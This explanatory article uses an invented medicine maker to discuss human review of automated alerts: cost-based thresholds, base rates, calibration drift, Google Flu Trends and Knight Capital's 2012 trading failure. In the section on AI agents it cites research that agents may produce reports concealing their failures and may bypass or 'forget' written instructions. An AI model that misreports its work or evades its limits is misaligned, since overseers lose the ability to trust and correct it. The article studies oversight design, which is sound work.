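# Human review of automated alerts that trigger recalls, stock orders and targeted advertising

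## How an alert becomes a business action, and where a person can intervene

Many companies use software to monitor sales, customer complaints and outside conditions such as the weather, and to alert staff when a figure looks unusual. Some alerts lead to large steps, such as withdrawing a product, ordering more stock or starting an advertising campaign. Human review of automated alerts means having a person check such a step, before or after the company takes it, so that a mistake in the data or software does not waste money or injure a customer.

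Simply adding a person to an automated system is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes, often because that person has too little control over the system, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions. How much control the person has depends first on where they stand in the chain from data to action.

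### One week of illness, three alerts

The company Pellow and all its figures are invented. It makes one product, a cold medicine for children, and sells it through pharmacies and supermarkets. It collects complaints from parents, daily sales from the shops' tills, and weekly counts of respiratory illness in each region.

In the second week of November, the illness count in one region jumps. Pellow's software combines the count with recent sales and forecasts that shops in the region will sell about 9,000 bottles next week, compared with the normal 6,000. The company has set the alert threshold at 7,500 bottles, the most the regional warehouse can supply. Because the forecast is above the threshold, the software sends an alert to a planner.

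The software proposes an extra order of 3,000 bottles, which includes a safety margin. The planner checks that the illness count is not a typing error and that no other delivery is on its way. She then cuts the order to 1,500 because the medicine has a short shelf life. When a person changes or rejects the system's recommendation like this, it is called an override.

The order also affects the next forecast, because next week's sales become part of the data. If the planner had ordered nothing and the shelves had run empty, the tills would have recorded 7,500 sales but not the parents who left without a bottle, and the next forecast would have been too low.

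The same jump in illness also crosses the marketing department's threshold, so the software proposes a campaign aimed at parents in the region. If the campaign raises sales and nobody records that it ran, the stock forecast will attribute the whole increase to illness.

The third alert comes from complaints. Pellow usually receives six a week from this region, one for every 1,000 bottles. In the third week of November it receives nine, and the threshold for an alert is eight. Nine complaints for 9,000 bottles is the usual rate, so a reviewer who knows about the extra sales could close the alert. But six of the nine parents describe a child who was hard to wake, and all six bottles come from one batch. This is a safety signal, information suggesting that a product may cause harm and that this needs investigation. Pellow can place a hold on the batch, a reversible stop on shipping or selling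 it while the company checks its safety. Or it can start a recall, which removes or corrects a product already supplied, usually with a public notice.

### False alarms, misses and the habits of reviewers

A false alarm is an alert with no real problem or opportunity behind it. A miss is a real problem or opportunity for which the system raised no alert or someone dismissed the alert. If the reviewer had checked only the complaint rate and dismissed the alert, Pellow would have had a miss.

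Reducing misses tends to increase false alarms, and vice versa. A system built to minimise misses above all else will probably raise frequent false alarms, according to FAA's *Automation*, a chapter of the US aviation regulator's 2003 design standard. The FAA also notes that when the base rate is low, meaning few of the cases screened have the real problem, an alarm may be unlikely to be true even if the warning system is very sensitive. Dangerous batches of medicine are rare, so Pellow should expect many of its safety alerts to be false, however good its software.

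That expectation can lead to alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to alerts when there are many and most are false. The FAA calls this the "cry-wolf" phenomenon and describes users who ignore, mistrust or switch off their alarms. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, and the FAA divides the resulting errors into omission and commission. An error of omission happens when a person overlooks a problem because the automation failed to flag it, as when a quality manager dismisses a worried pharmacist's phone call because her screen shows no alert. An error of commission happens when a person accepts an automated decision without cross-checking it or despite contrary evidence. Pellow's planner would have made this error by approving 3,000 bottles because of a mistyped illness count. The same reviewer may therefore approve a wrong order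 and later dismiss a valid safety alert.

### Three positions for the reviewer

With approval before action, the system does not act until a named person agrees. With a veto window, it acts after a set time unless a person stops it. With review after action, it acts alone, and people later check all or a sample of its actions.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that requiring a person's approval differs in kind from giving them a window in which to veto, although the FAA's ten-step scale of automation ranks the veto window just one step above approval. A process that needs approval produces nothing without the reviewer, whereas a process with a veto window runs without the reviewer, who can step in to redirect it. If the reviewer is ill, asleep or busy, an action that needs approval therefore doesn't happen, but an action open to veto goes ahead.

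Human approval can keep a false alarm from becoming an action. In 1983, for example, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles after mistaking sunlight reflected off clouds for a launch. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report implausible, partly because the number was so small. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Justifying Human Involvement in the AI Decision-Making Loop* recounts the case but cautions against drawing too much from a single example. Approval doesn't help when the system misses a real event, because a person who only responds to alerts then has nothing to approve. It also delays correct actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) ranks approval as the strongest and slowest form of control, but one that degrades into rubber-stamping as the number of decisions grows.

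A veto window avoids that delay, but it prevents only the errors that somebody notices in time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that people who monitor a running system need some signal that separates a bad action from an unusual one. Pellow's extra order in November was unusual but correct. Someone who vetoed every unusual order would block the kind of order the company bought a forecasting system for.

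Review after an action comes too late to change that action. According to Baum and Laux, it changes future decisions instead, for example through new settings or retraining. It can expose a pattern that no single case reveals, such as a forecast that runs too high in one region every week. It can also uncover cases the system missed, if reviewers sample cases without an alert as well as cases with one. Whether a review comes before or after the action depends on when the action takes effect, not when the software computes it. If Pellow's software computes orders at noon and a planner releases them at six, she is reviewing before the action.

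Baum and Laux add that a person can also set limits before the system runs. Their example is a car's emergency brake, which acts too fast for anyone to correct, but a person can adjust its sensitivity beforehand. A maximum order size or a list of forbidden advertising audiences works the same way.

A person in any of these positions can have the authority to intervene but little practical ability to do so. The EDPS reports that Poland's public employment services used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Client advisers had the authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

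### Fixed rules, forecasts and AI agents

The reviewer's checks depend on what produced the alert. Pellow's "eight complaints" is a fixed rule. Anyone can understand it and verify in a minute that it was applied correctly, but it ignores everything else, including a week of unusually high sales. A statistical or machine-learning forecast estimates the expected figure from past data. For these complaints, it would have allowed for the extra sales, expected nine complaints and raised no alert. The fixed rule brought the bad batch to a person's attention by luck. A reviewer can rarely redo a forecast by hand, so she has to check the input data and whether anything about this week differs from the weeks used for the estimate.

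Both methods deliver a single result, and the company has decided in advance what may follow from it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, describes AI agents, by contrast, as software that can plan, decide and act with some independence over several steps towards a user's goal. If Pellow told an agent to keep the region in stock all winter, the agent might query the warehouse, write to a second supplier, agree a price, place the order and then book advertising to clear the surplus, without anyone having set that sequence in advance.

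An AI agent takes much more work to review than an older system that produces a single prediction or risk score. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), an agent's many intermediate steps appear faster than a person can meaningfully review them. Users who must keep approving prompts stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue. Reviewers can't safely rely on the agent's own summary instead, because Mitchell and colleagues note that agents can produce reports that conceal failures.

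IMDA describes four levels of human involvement: a person approves every action, approves significant steps such as any payment, approves only critical steps such as payments above a fixed amount, or observes, with a possible audit later. IMDA also prefers limits built into the surrounding system to written instructions, which an agent may bypass or "forget". For Pellow, that means setting a spending cap in the purchasing software, where it applies regardless of what the agent plans.

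### Why one procedure cannot serve all three actions

Pellow's three actions have little in common beyond the alert that starts them.

| | Recall | Larger stock order | Advertising campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time available** | Hours, since children go on taking the medicine | Until the day's ordering deadline | Days for the launch, milliseconds for each advertisement |
| **Can Pellow undo it?** | A hold, yes; a public notice, hardly | Until the delivery leaves; after that the surplus sells slowly or expires | It can stop the campaign, but cannot take back advertisements shown or data shared |
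| **Number in a day** | Almost always none | Dozens | A few launches at most, but thousands of advertisements |
| **Who pays for an error** | The firm for a false alarm, children for a miss | Mostly the firm; customers if shelves are empty | The firm, and people who never bought anything |

The obstacle to human review of stock orders is their volume. According to a company figure reported in the trade magazine Chain Store Age, the British supermarket chain Morrisons automates over 13 million ordering decisions a day across 491 stores. At ten seconds per decision, checking them all would occupy about 4,500 people on eight-hour shifts. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, notes that continuous manual checking raises cost and mental workload, and that reviewers differ over what counts as correct. It concludes that companies need to be selective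 about what they check. Selective checking suits stock orders well because most single errors cost little and the next day's order can correct them.

Advertising bids happen too fast and too often for any number of staff to review each one. Websites auction their empty advertising space in the milliseconds before an advertisement appears, according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says there are billions of these auctions a day and that a single one can pass data about a person, often including inferred health conditions, to dozens or even hundreds of companies. Pellow's marketing manager can approve the campaign, its audience and its budget, and can halt it later, but she controls individual bids only through the limits she set beforehand.

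The people in those auctions may never have heard of Pellow. The FTC charged the data broker Mobilewalla with unfairly collecting people's sensitive data from advertising exchanges, even when it placed no advertisement. Someone harmed in this way has no purchase to return and probably does not know whom to blame. The firm may therefore never receive data about the error, whereas a bad stock order shows up in the next week's figures.

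Recalls are rare enough for a person to spend hours on each one, so the difficulty is what happens while the company waits for a decision. IMDA advises denying an action by default when no approver can be reached. That is sensible for a payment, but it would leave a suspect medicine on sale. Pellow would do better to let the software stop sales immediately, since a person can lift the hold, and to require a named person to approve the public notice. The FAA standard supports requiring approval for the notice, because it limits automation to suggesting a preferred option at most where uncertainty and risk are greater.

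Some firms already divide their reviews along these lines. Dayos, a software company in IMDA's collection of cases, scored each type of internal IT request by how severe an error would be, whether staff could reverse it, and whether human review was realistic. Its agent handles 60 per cent of requests without an engineer, with regular audits of a sample. Another 30 per cent need an engineer's approval, and the agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10 per cent. The case study reports savings on licences but not the number of wrong actions, so it shows that a firm can run such a scheme but not how well the scheme catches errors.

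With separate procedures, someone must also have the authority to stop the extra stock order and the advertising campaign when Pellow holds the suspect batch. On that day, the order may still be in transit and the campaign may still be encouraging parents to buy.

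## Setting the level at which a forecast raises an alert

Pellow uses the same threshold of eight complaints whether the alert might lead to a hold or a public recall. A hold delays one batch for a few days, but a recall is very hard to take back, so Pellow should require stronger evidence for a recall. How much stronger depends on what each mistake would cost. All the dollar amounts and batch counts for Pellow are illustrative, and a real company would need its own.

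### The cost of each mistake

Call the probability that a batch is defective p, the cost of acting needlessly C, and the loss from failing to act on a defective batch L. If Pellow acts, it wastes C whenever the batch turns out to be sound, which comes to (1 − p) × C on average. If it does nothing, it loses p × L on average. Acting is cheaper when p × L is larger than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

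p > C / (C + L)

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) takes this rule from the computer scientist Charles Elkan and notes that the threshold is 50% only if a false alarm costs as much as a missed event.

Suppose holding a sound batch costs Pellow $20,000 in tests and late deliveries, and leaving a defective batch on sale for those few days does $1 million of harm. The threshold for a hold is 20,000 / 1,020,000, or about 2%. Recalling a sound batch costs $5 million, and never recalling a defective one costs $20 million, so the threshold for a recall is 5 / 25, or 20%.

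Doctors use a similar pair of thresholds. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease*, a study of general practitioners, describes a 1980 model in which a doctor does nothing below one probability of disease, treats without further tests above a higher one, and investigates in between. Pellow would leave a batch on sale below 2%, hold and investigate it between 2% and 20%, and recall it above 20%. A stock order needs a quantity rather than a yes or no, so planners balance the same two mistakes with a different formula.

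L is easy to get wrong because its meaning depends on the formula. Weather forecasters often write the threshold as C/L, as does *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces that formula to a 1922 paper on weather warnings. In C/L, L is the whole loss from an event nobody prepared for, and the formula assumes that acting costs the same whether or not the event happens. A recall fits this assumption, since Pellow pays $5 million for it whether or not the batch is defective. If recalling a defective batch would prevent $25 million of damage, failing to recall it leaves Pellow and its customers $20 million worse off than recalling it. Both formulas then give 20%, as 5/25 or as 5/(5 + 20). Putting the full $25 million into C/(C + L) would give 17%, which is too low.

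L also has to match the event in the forecast. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, warn doctors against counting the same outcome in both the probability and the loss. Suppose one defective batch in four injures a child. If Pellow's software estimates the chance of a defect, L should be the average loss over all defective batches, including those that injure nobody. If the software estimates the chance of an injury, its estimate already accounts for the one-in-four chance that a defective batch injures a child, so L should be the full loss from an injury.

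Because the consequences of an error can vary by case, *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* allows a different threshold for each case. Holding a batch in July does Pellow little harm. Holding the last batch in the warehouse during an illness peak leaves children without medicine, so C is higher and Pellow should require somewhat more evidence before holding it.

### Why most alerts about rare problems are false

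A hypothetical manufacturer, much larger than Pellow but with the same costs, screens 10,000 batches a year, of which 10 are defective. Its detector flags 90% of the defective batches and 2% of the sound ones.

| | Defective | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 9 | about 200 | about 209 |
| **No alert** | 1 | about 9,790 | about 9,791 |
| **Total** | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Only 9 of the 209 alerts, or about 4%, are correct. The detector wrongly flags just 2% of sound batches, but there are so many sound batches that these false alerts number twenty times the defective batches.

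A forecast of 4 per cent is high enough to justify holding a batch but far too low to justify recalling it. Holding all 209 batches would prevent $9 million of harm and waste $4 million on sound batches, whereas recalling them all would prevent $180 million of harm and waste $1 billion.

The same detector would justify different actions at a different base rate. If only 1 batch in 10,000 were defective, fewer than 1 alert in 200 would be correct, and even a hold would cost more than it saved. If a bad supplier raised the number of defective batches to 100 in 10,000, 31% of alerts would be correct, which is enough to justify a recall on the alert alone. A buyer therefore learns little from a vendor's claim that a detector "catches 90%" without also knowing the rate of false alarms and the buyer's own base rate.

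Overall accuracy is even less informative. The detector gets about 201 batches wrong, which makes it 98% accurate. Software that never raised an alert would get only 10 wrong and be 99.9% accurate. Flores and colleagues show that accuracy gives both kinds of error equal weight. Yet in their survey of 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024, accuracy was the most common measure at two of the conferences.

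A reviewer who opens one of these alerts starts with a 4% chance that the batch is defective, and she looks for evidence that moves this figure above 20% or close to zero. Suppose the manufacturer keeps a sample of every batch, and a laboratory test fails 8 of the 9 defective batches in the queue and 10 of the 200 sound ones. Of the 18 batches that fail, 8 are defective, or 44%, which justifies a recall. Of the 191 that pass, 1 is defective, or about 0.5%, so the reviewer can lift the hold. Evidence helps only if it is more common in one group than in the other. If sound batches in the queue get angry online reviews as often as defective ones do, reading the reviews leaves the figure at 4%.

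The 4% figure is also an average. If the software gives each batch its own probability, the manufacturer can set the alert at 2%. It then has no reason to hold a batch at 1% just because the old alert rule grouped it with a batch at 30%.

At 30 minutes an alert, reviewing all 209 takes about 104 hours, or nearly 12 hours for each defective batch in the queue. Raising the alert threshold would shorten the queue but remove some defective batches from it. If the manufacturer has only 50 hours, it can't decide whether to review each alert separately, because reviewing one batch means leaving another. For a fixed quota like this, Flores and colleagues recommend judging a system by how well it ranks cases. Reviewers would start with the batches most likely to be defective, and the software should keep the rest on hold until someone reviews them.

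### Checking that "20%" means one time in five

The cost rule assumes that the forecast is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often the event happens. For example, about one in five batches given a 20% chance of being defective should turn out to be defective.

A single batch can't show whether a forecast's probability is accurate, as *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) explains. The usual check is to group many past forecasts by probability and compare each group with what happened, often on a graph called a reliability diagram. The paper reproduces a table from 1920 that does this for 123 rain forecasts. Rain followed 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%. Those forecasts look too low, but if one of the 8 rainy days had been dry, the figure would have been 47%, which is inside the range.

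Small samples are a bigger problem for recalls. If a company has five batches a year with a forecast of 20%, it should expect one to be defective, but finding none or two would be weak evidence that the forecasts were wrong. It can check its forecasts sooner near the hold threshold, where it has more cases. It also has to test some batches that raised no alert, since otherwise it will count batches with undetected defects as sound.

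Some systems produce a score that ranks cases but isn't a probability. A risk score of 80 out of 100 may mean only that a batch looks worse than one scoring 60. *To do or not to do* (2021), a paper on cost-based decisions, notes that such a score can't be used with a cost-based threshold.

Even a score between 0 and 1 can be a poor estimate of probability. In *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) examined a neural network that had sorted 10,000 pictures into vehicles and animals, and found its scores much too close to 0 and 1. They used the actual outcomes to fit a formula that moved the scores back towards the middle. Silva Filho and colleagues describe how to fit such corrections on data the model hasn't trained on. The company can then change its estimates of C and L, and move the threshold to match, without refitting the correction.

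Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. The large manufacturer could give every batch the same 0.1% chance of being defective and be perfectly calibrated, but it couldn't use those forecasts to choose which batches to hold.

### How a good forecast goes wrong

A forecast can also lose its calibration, which is called calibration drift. Franck and colleagues give the example of a factory whose model predicts which parts will fail inspection. When the factory changes its material supplier, the model's probabilities are no longer accurate. *Beyond P-Values* (2026), a paper on medical prediction, notes that clinicians also adapt to a model's outputs, which may make drift worse. If pharmacists learned that Pellow counts complaints, they might start to report every mild one, and the count would rise even if the medicine had not changed.

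A model's predicted probabilities can drift away from real outcomes while its overall accuracy remains stable, according to *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how medical AI degrades. A company that tracks only accuracy may not notice this drift.

Franck and colleagues propose a chart that keeps a running total of the evidence that forecasts and outcomes no longer match, so many small errors can eventually push the total past a limit. The chart requires only the forecasts and outcomes, so a company can use it on a vendor's software without knowing how the software works.

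Checks for drift produce false alarms. Someone who runs a standard statistical test every day, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, should expect about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing has changed. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) presents a monitor that keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level, such as 5%, however long it runs. In simulations, however, the monitor took substantially longer to detect a change that at first affected only some kinds of case.

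### Google Flu Trends

From 2008 to 2015, Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate how many people were seeing a doctor with flu-like illness. *Social media*, a review of tools for tracking outbreaks, reports that Google tested 50 million common searches and kept the 45 that best matched past figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC's figures arrive late, so an estimate for the current week would help a company like Pellow, which has to order medicine in advance.

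With so many searches to choose from, some were bound to match past flu seasons by coincidence. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) calls the first version of Google Flu Trends "part flu detector, part winter detector". That version missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began outside the usual flu season. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by Google and CDC staff, describes a model updated in September 2009 with data from the start of the pandemic.

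Lazer and colleagues found that the updated model overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011. In early 2013, its estimate was more than double the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness that the CDC reported. Lazer and colleagues think changes to Google's search engine are a more likely cause than news coverage. Google had begun to suggest related searches, and to show possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as "fever". Both changes could increase flu searches without more people falling ill. News coverage may also have prompted healthy people to search for flu, but Lazer and colleagues doubt that this explains two years of errors.

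The errors in Google's flu estimates were large but not hard to find. Lazer and colleagues report that three-week-old CDC figures matched current flu levels more closely than Google's estimates did, and that combining the two sources worked better than using either alone.

Kandula and Shaman (2019) judged the search data less harshly in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*. They point out that most earlier studies had compared Google's estimates with the CDC's final figures, although officials at the time had only early figures, which the CDC later revised. Google still did worse in a fairer comparison with those early figures. Its average squared error was 2.5 times theirs, even without the disastrous 2012–13 season.

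Kandula and Shaman then corrected each week's Google estimate with recent CDC data. This reduced the squared error by 44% over four ordinary seasons and by 89% in 2012–13. The corrected estimates were better overall than estimates from early CDC data alone in the ordinary seasons, but still worse in 2012–13. Adding them to the CDC data nevertheless reduced the average error of forecasts for the next one to four weeks in every season, although the improvement in 2012–13 could have been chance. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* also supports regular correction. Its model, which constantly updated the link between searches and flu, had an error 16% to 53% lower than a model that used past flu levels alone.

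If Pellow used search data, a planner who received an alert should compare the last few weeks' estimates with the official counts. If the estimates were too high every week, this week's is probably too high as well.

### When the costs are guesses

Nobody knows C and L exactly. Pellow can work out the cost of a hold from past deliveries, but the loss from a missed recall includes injuries to children, and any dollar figure for those is partly a guess and partly a value judgement. Any threshold calculated from C and L is therefore approximate.

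Often, though, a rough guess at L and C is enough for managers to agree on a decision, even if they disagree about the exact figures. The large manufacturer has about 22 false alerts for every true one, so acting on every alert is worthwhile if L is more than 22 times C. For a hold, L is 50 times C, so a hold would still be right if the manufacturer had overestimated L by a factor of two. For a recall, L is only 4 times C, and it would have to be more than five times larger to justify recalling on the alert alone.

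A manager who can't put a price on an injury can say how many needless holds she would accept to stop one defective batch. If her answer is 50, her threshold is a probability of about 2%. Doctors often weigh such harms by intuition, according to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*. They may treat malaria, which can kill quickly, even when it is not very likely, but want to be almost certain of cancer before they start chemotherapy.

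The guess does matter when the probability falls within the range of plausible thresholds. Suppose tests put a batch's probability at 25%, and Pellow's managers think L is somewhere between $10 million and $40 million. The threshold for a recall is then between 11% and 33%, so some managers would recall the batch and others wouldn't. They should keep the batch on hold until they get more evidence about it or decide on L.

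The threshold also depends on whose losses the company counts. If Pellow counted only its own $5 million in refunds and legal costs, its recall threshold would rise from 20% to 50%, and children would bear the additional risk.

Which forecast is best can also depend on the plausible range of harm from false alarms and missed cases. Guidelines disagree on whether doctors should offer a woman tamoxifen, a drug that helps prevent breast cancer, once her risk of the disease reaches 1.66% or only once it reaches 3%. Flores and colleagues compared four models of that risk. The one they had tuned to a threshold of 2% scored worst across all thresholds, but best between 1.66% and 3%.

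A forecast may be useful for one action and worthless for another. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports that a single forecast of unusual weather one day ahead had value only if C/L was between about 0.06 and 0.56, while a set of forecasts had value from 0.01 to 0.89. A company with a threshold of 2% would have gained nothing from the single forecast. Pellow should therefore test a detector before buying it, both at probabilities around 2% for holds and between 11% and 33% for recalls.

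## Deciding which alerts wait for a person, and who that person is

Once Pellow has set its thresholds, it knows which actions are probably worth taking, but it still has to decide which should wait for a person's approval. A reviewer costs money, delays good actions and sometimes blocks them, so requiring approval is worthwhile only when it prevents larger losses than it causes.

### What an approval is worth

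The value of approval is the loss that reviewers prevent, minus the cost of the good actions they wrongly block, their time and the delay. Suppose 2% of Pellow's stock orders are wrong and the planner catches 60% of those. She also blocks 5% of the good orders, which loses $100 in sales each time. Her time costs $10 per order and the delay costs $5. The average value of her review then depends on how much money a wrong order loses.

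| Average per order | A wrong order loses $3,000 | A wrong order loses $500 |
|---|---|---|
| **Losses prevented** | $36.00 | $6.00 |
| **Good orders blocked** | −$4.90 | −$4.90 |
| **Review time** | −$10.00 | −$10.00 |
| **Delay** | −$5.00 | −$5.00 |
| **Result** | gain of about $16 | loss of about $14 |

The $36 is 2% × 60% × $3,000, and the $4.90 is 98% × 5% × $100. Review breaks even when a wrong order costs about $1,660.

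The 60% catch rate is the figure a company is most likely to guess. At $3,000 per wrong order, review loses money if the planner catches fewer than a third of the wrong orders, so Pellow should measure her catch rate with test alerts. Even if she catches 60%, recovering only half of each loss would turn the $16 gain into a loss of about $2.

Pellow could review only some of its orders. Suppose it places 1,000 orders a month, of which 20 are wrong, and the $10 pays for ten minutes of the planner's time. At $3,000 per wrong order, reviewing all 1,000 takes her 167 hours and gains $16,100. If a simple rule could pick out 100 orders that include 10 of the wrong ones, reviewing only those would take 17 hours and gain $16,050. Reviewing the other 900 would take another 150 hours and add $50. At $500 per wrong order, reviewing everything loses $13,900, but reviewing the 100 selected orders gains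 $1,050.

### Writing the routing rules

Routing rules can send an action to a reviewer based on its size, its novelty, the system's confidence in it, whether the company can reverse it, and whether it could harm people.

| Criterion | Example of a rule for Pellow | What the rule lets through |
|---|---|---|
| **Size** | Any order above $10,000 | Many small orders that add up |
| **Novelty** | Demand more than 40% above or below its recent average, or a new supplier | A normal-looking order based on wrong data |
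| **Confidence** | Any forecast with a stated confidence below 0.70 | Confident mistakes |
| **Reversibility** | Any order that Pellow can't cancel the next day | Mistakes that Pellow could reverse but nobody notices |
| **Harm to people** | Any step that puts a suspect batch back on sale | Harms that nobody thought to list |

An action should wait if it meets any one of these conditions. If Pellow averaged them into one score, a low price could offset a risk to children.

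In *Flowr*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) describe a prototype with rules of this kind, which they built with a large supermarket chain. One of its six language-model agents drafts the purchase orders, with written instructions to flag a product for human review if the forecast's confidence is below 0.70, if demand is more than 40% above its four-week average, or if no supplier has a reliability score above 0.80. Pellow's November forecast of 9,000 bottles, 50% above normal, would have met the condition on demand. A sudden fall in demand would not, even though a fall in recorded sales can mean that shelves are empty.

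Bandara and colleagues report no test of these levels. Supply chain managers rated the draft orders 4.7 out of 5 for correctness, completeness and usability, but that rating can't show whether 0.70 works better than 0.60 or 0.80, or how many wrong orders would pass without a flag.

The paper's sample output has eight orders worth $30,203 in total and two flags, neither for low confidence. One flag is on the avocado order, the smallest in the sample at $399, because a promotion had raised demand by 52%. A $5,890 bread order has no flag, since none of the three conditions concerns an order's size. The other flag is on rice, because the usual supplier's reliability score was only 0.71 and the replacement charged 10.9% more. Under the instructions, a score below 0.75 is a reason to look for another supplier, but a reason to involve a person only if no supplier scores above 0.80. The order table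 doesn't give the replacement's score.

The extra caution over the rice does no harm, but a language model that adds flags loosely might also miss some that are needed. So routing rules, like spending caps, are safer in ordinary code than in an agent's instructions.

In Flowr, a manager has to approve every purchase order, and the flags only show her where to look. But Bandara and colleagues also say that each draft order goes to the manager and the agent that contacts suppliers at the same time. A company that copies the design should make sure this agent can't send an order before the manager approves it.

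Pellow could test its own levels on last year's orders. For each possible level, it would count how many orders the rule would have sent to the planner and how many of those turned out to be wrong, then use both numbers in the calculation of what approval is worth. It should also send her a random sample of the orders that no rule selects.

### Why the system's confidence is not enough

Routing alerts by confidence score alone is simple because the software supplies a single number, but it can miss problems that the software can't detect. If someone enters last week's illness count again by mistake, the score may be as high as usual.

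The EDPS warns that automated systems often can't reliably assess the limits of their own abilities. In 2016, for example, a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, so it couldn't flag the truck as a doubtful case, and the crash was fatal. Even a system that detects high uncertainty may carry on unless its designers have built in a way to hand the case to a person.

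Confidence also leaves out the consequences of being wrong. If Pellow's software is 95% confident that a batch is sound, that implies a 5% chance that it isn't, well above the 2% threshold for a hold. The scores may not be calibrated either. Flowr's scores come with the forecasts from another AI agent, and Bandara and colleagues don't report comparing the scores with actual sales.

The EDPS still recommends showing confidence scores to reviewers. It also suggests that a system assessing welfare claims should alert a person when a claimant's income records conflict with the income they declared, a safeguard that doesn't depend on those scores. Similarly, Pellow could send an order to the planner when the illness count jumps in one region but the shops' daily sales there stay flat.

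### Taking the reversible step first

Some alerts are too urgent to wait for a person but too uncertain to justify the full action. In these cases, the company can take a smaller, reversible step immediately and let a reviewer decide whether to take the full action.

Suppose an alert on Saturday morning indicates a 4% chance that a batch is defective, and nobody can approve a hold until Monday. If the $1 million of harm from a defective batch builds up evenly over four days, waiting until Monday allows $500,000 of it. At a 4% chance, that is a loss of $20,000 on average. Holding a sound batch over the weekend might cost $6,000 in late deliveries. The software should therefore place the hold on Saturday, and a person should decide on Monday whether to lift it or go further.

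Pellow can also split stock orders and campaigns into stages. The planner could order 1,500 bottles today and reserve another 1,500 with the supplier until Thursday's sales figures arrive. The marketing manager could run the campaign in one city for two days on a tenth of the budget. But the first stage is useful only if it provides evidence for the second. Two days of advertising might reveal a broken link or an unexpectedly high price, but probably not whether the illness forecast was right.

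A temporary step needs a deadline and a person responsible for it. If nobody reviews the hold, pharmacies may run short of medicine during the illness peak. The reservation can lapse if the planner misses her deadline, but if the quality manager misses his, the batch should stay on hold and the alert should go to someone more senior.

### Caps and stop controls

A cap limits the damage from mistakes that no reviewer sees. Pellow could cap each order at 3,000 bottles, but software that sent the same order fifty times would stay within that cap and still buy 150,000 bottles. Pellow therefore needs a second cap on the total, including orders that suppliers haven't yet delivered. The purchasing software should enforce both caps automatically. A person also needs a stop control that halts new and queued orders, with written conditions for using it.

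Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, lacked effective safeguards of this kind on the system that sent its orders to the stock market. In August 2012, a software error cost the company more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes how the error happened. Knight had prepared for a new trading programme by installing new code on eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked his work. That server still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and orders for the new programme activated it. The old code relied on a counter to detect when a customer's order was complete. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the code, so the server kept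 sending orders after it should have stopped.

From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent a group of employees emails that named the order system and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Power Peg was the old code. The group received 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the disaster if it had made the emails part of its monitoring.

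Once trading began, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could stop the orders. Its monitoring screen didn't display the limit, so anyone watching had to know it already, and the screen's figures became delayed and inaccurate when trading was heavy. The account also combined positions from several sources, which made the cause hard to find.

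Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and its technology team searched for the cause while the system was still trading. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code on those servers too. Knight made over 4 million trades while processing 212 customer orders. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, without admitting or denying most of the findings.

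Pellow's orders move more slowly than share trades, so its planner would probably have hours to stop a runaway order. But alerts sent to a shared inbox are just as easy to ignore at a medicine company. Each alert should go to a named person who understands it, and then to someone else if that person doesn't respond within a set time. For this to work, the company has to decide which messages are alerts and stop sending routine notices through the same channel.

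Knight also lacked a check comparing the orders entering its system with those leaving it. A similar check at Pellow would let a person stop the software from ordering 15,000 bottles when the planner had approved 1,500, even before anyone knew the cause.

The SEC also criticised Knight for fixing earlier problems too narrowly. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but didn't broadly consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

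### Who should decide

A reviewer has to know enough to disagree with the software. According to the EDPS, people who feel unqualified may defer to a system's apparent expertise. Pellow's planner can judge whether an order is plausible, but a report of a child who was hard to wake should go to someone with medical training.

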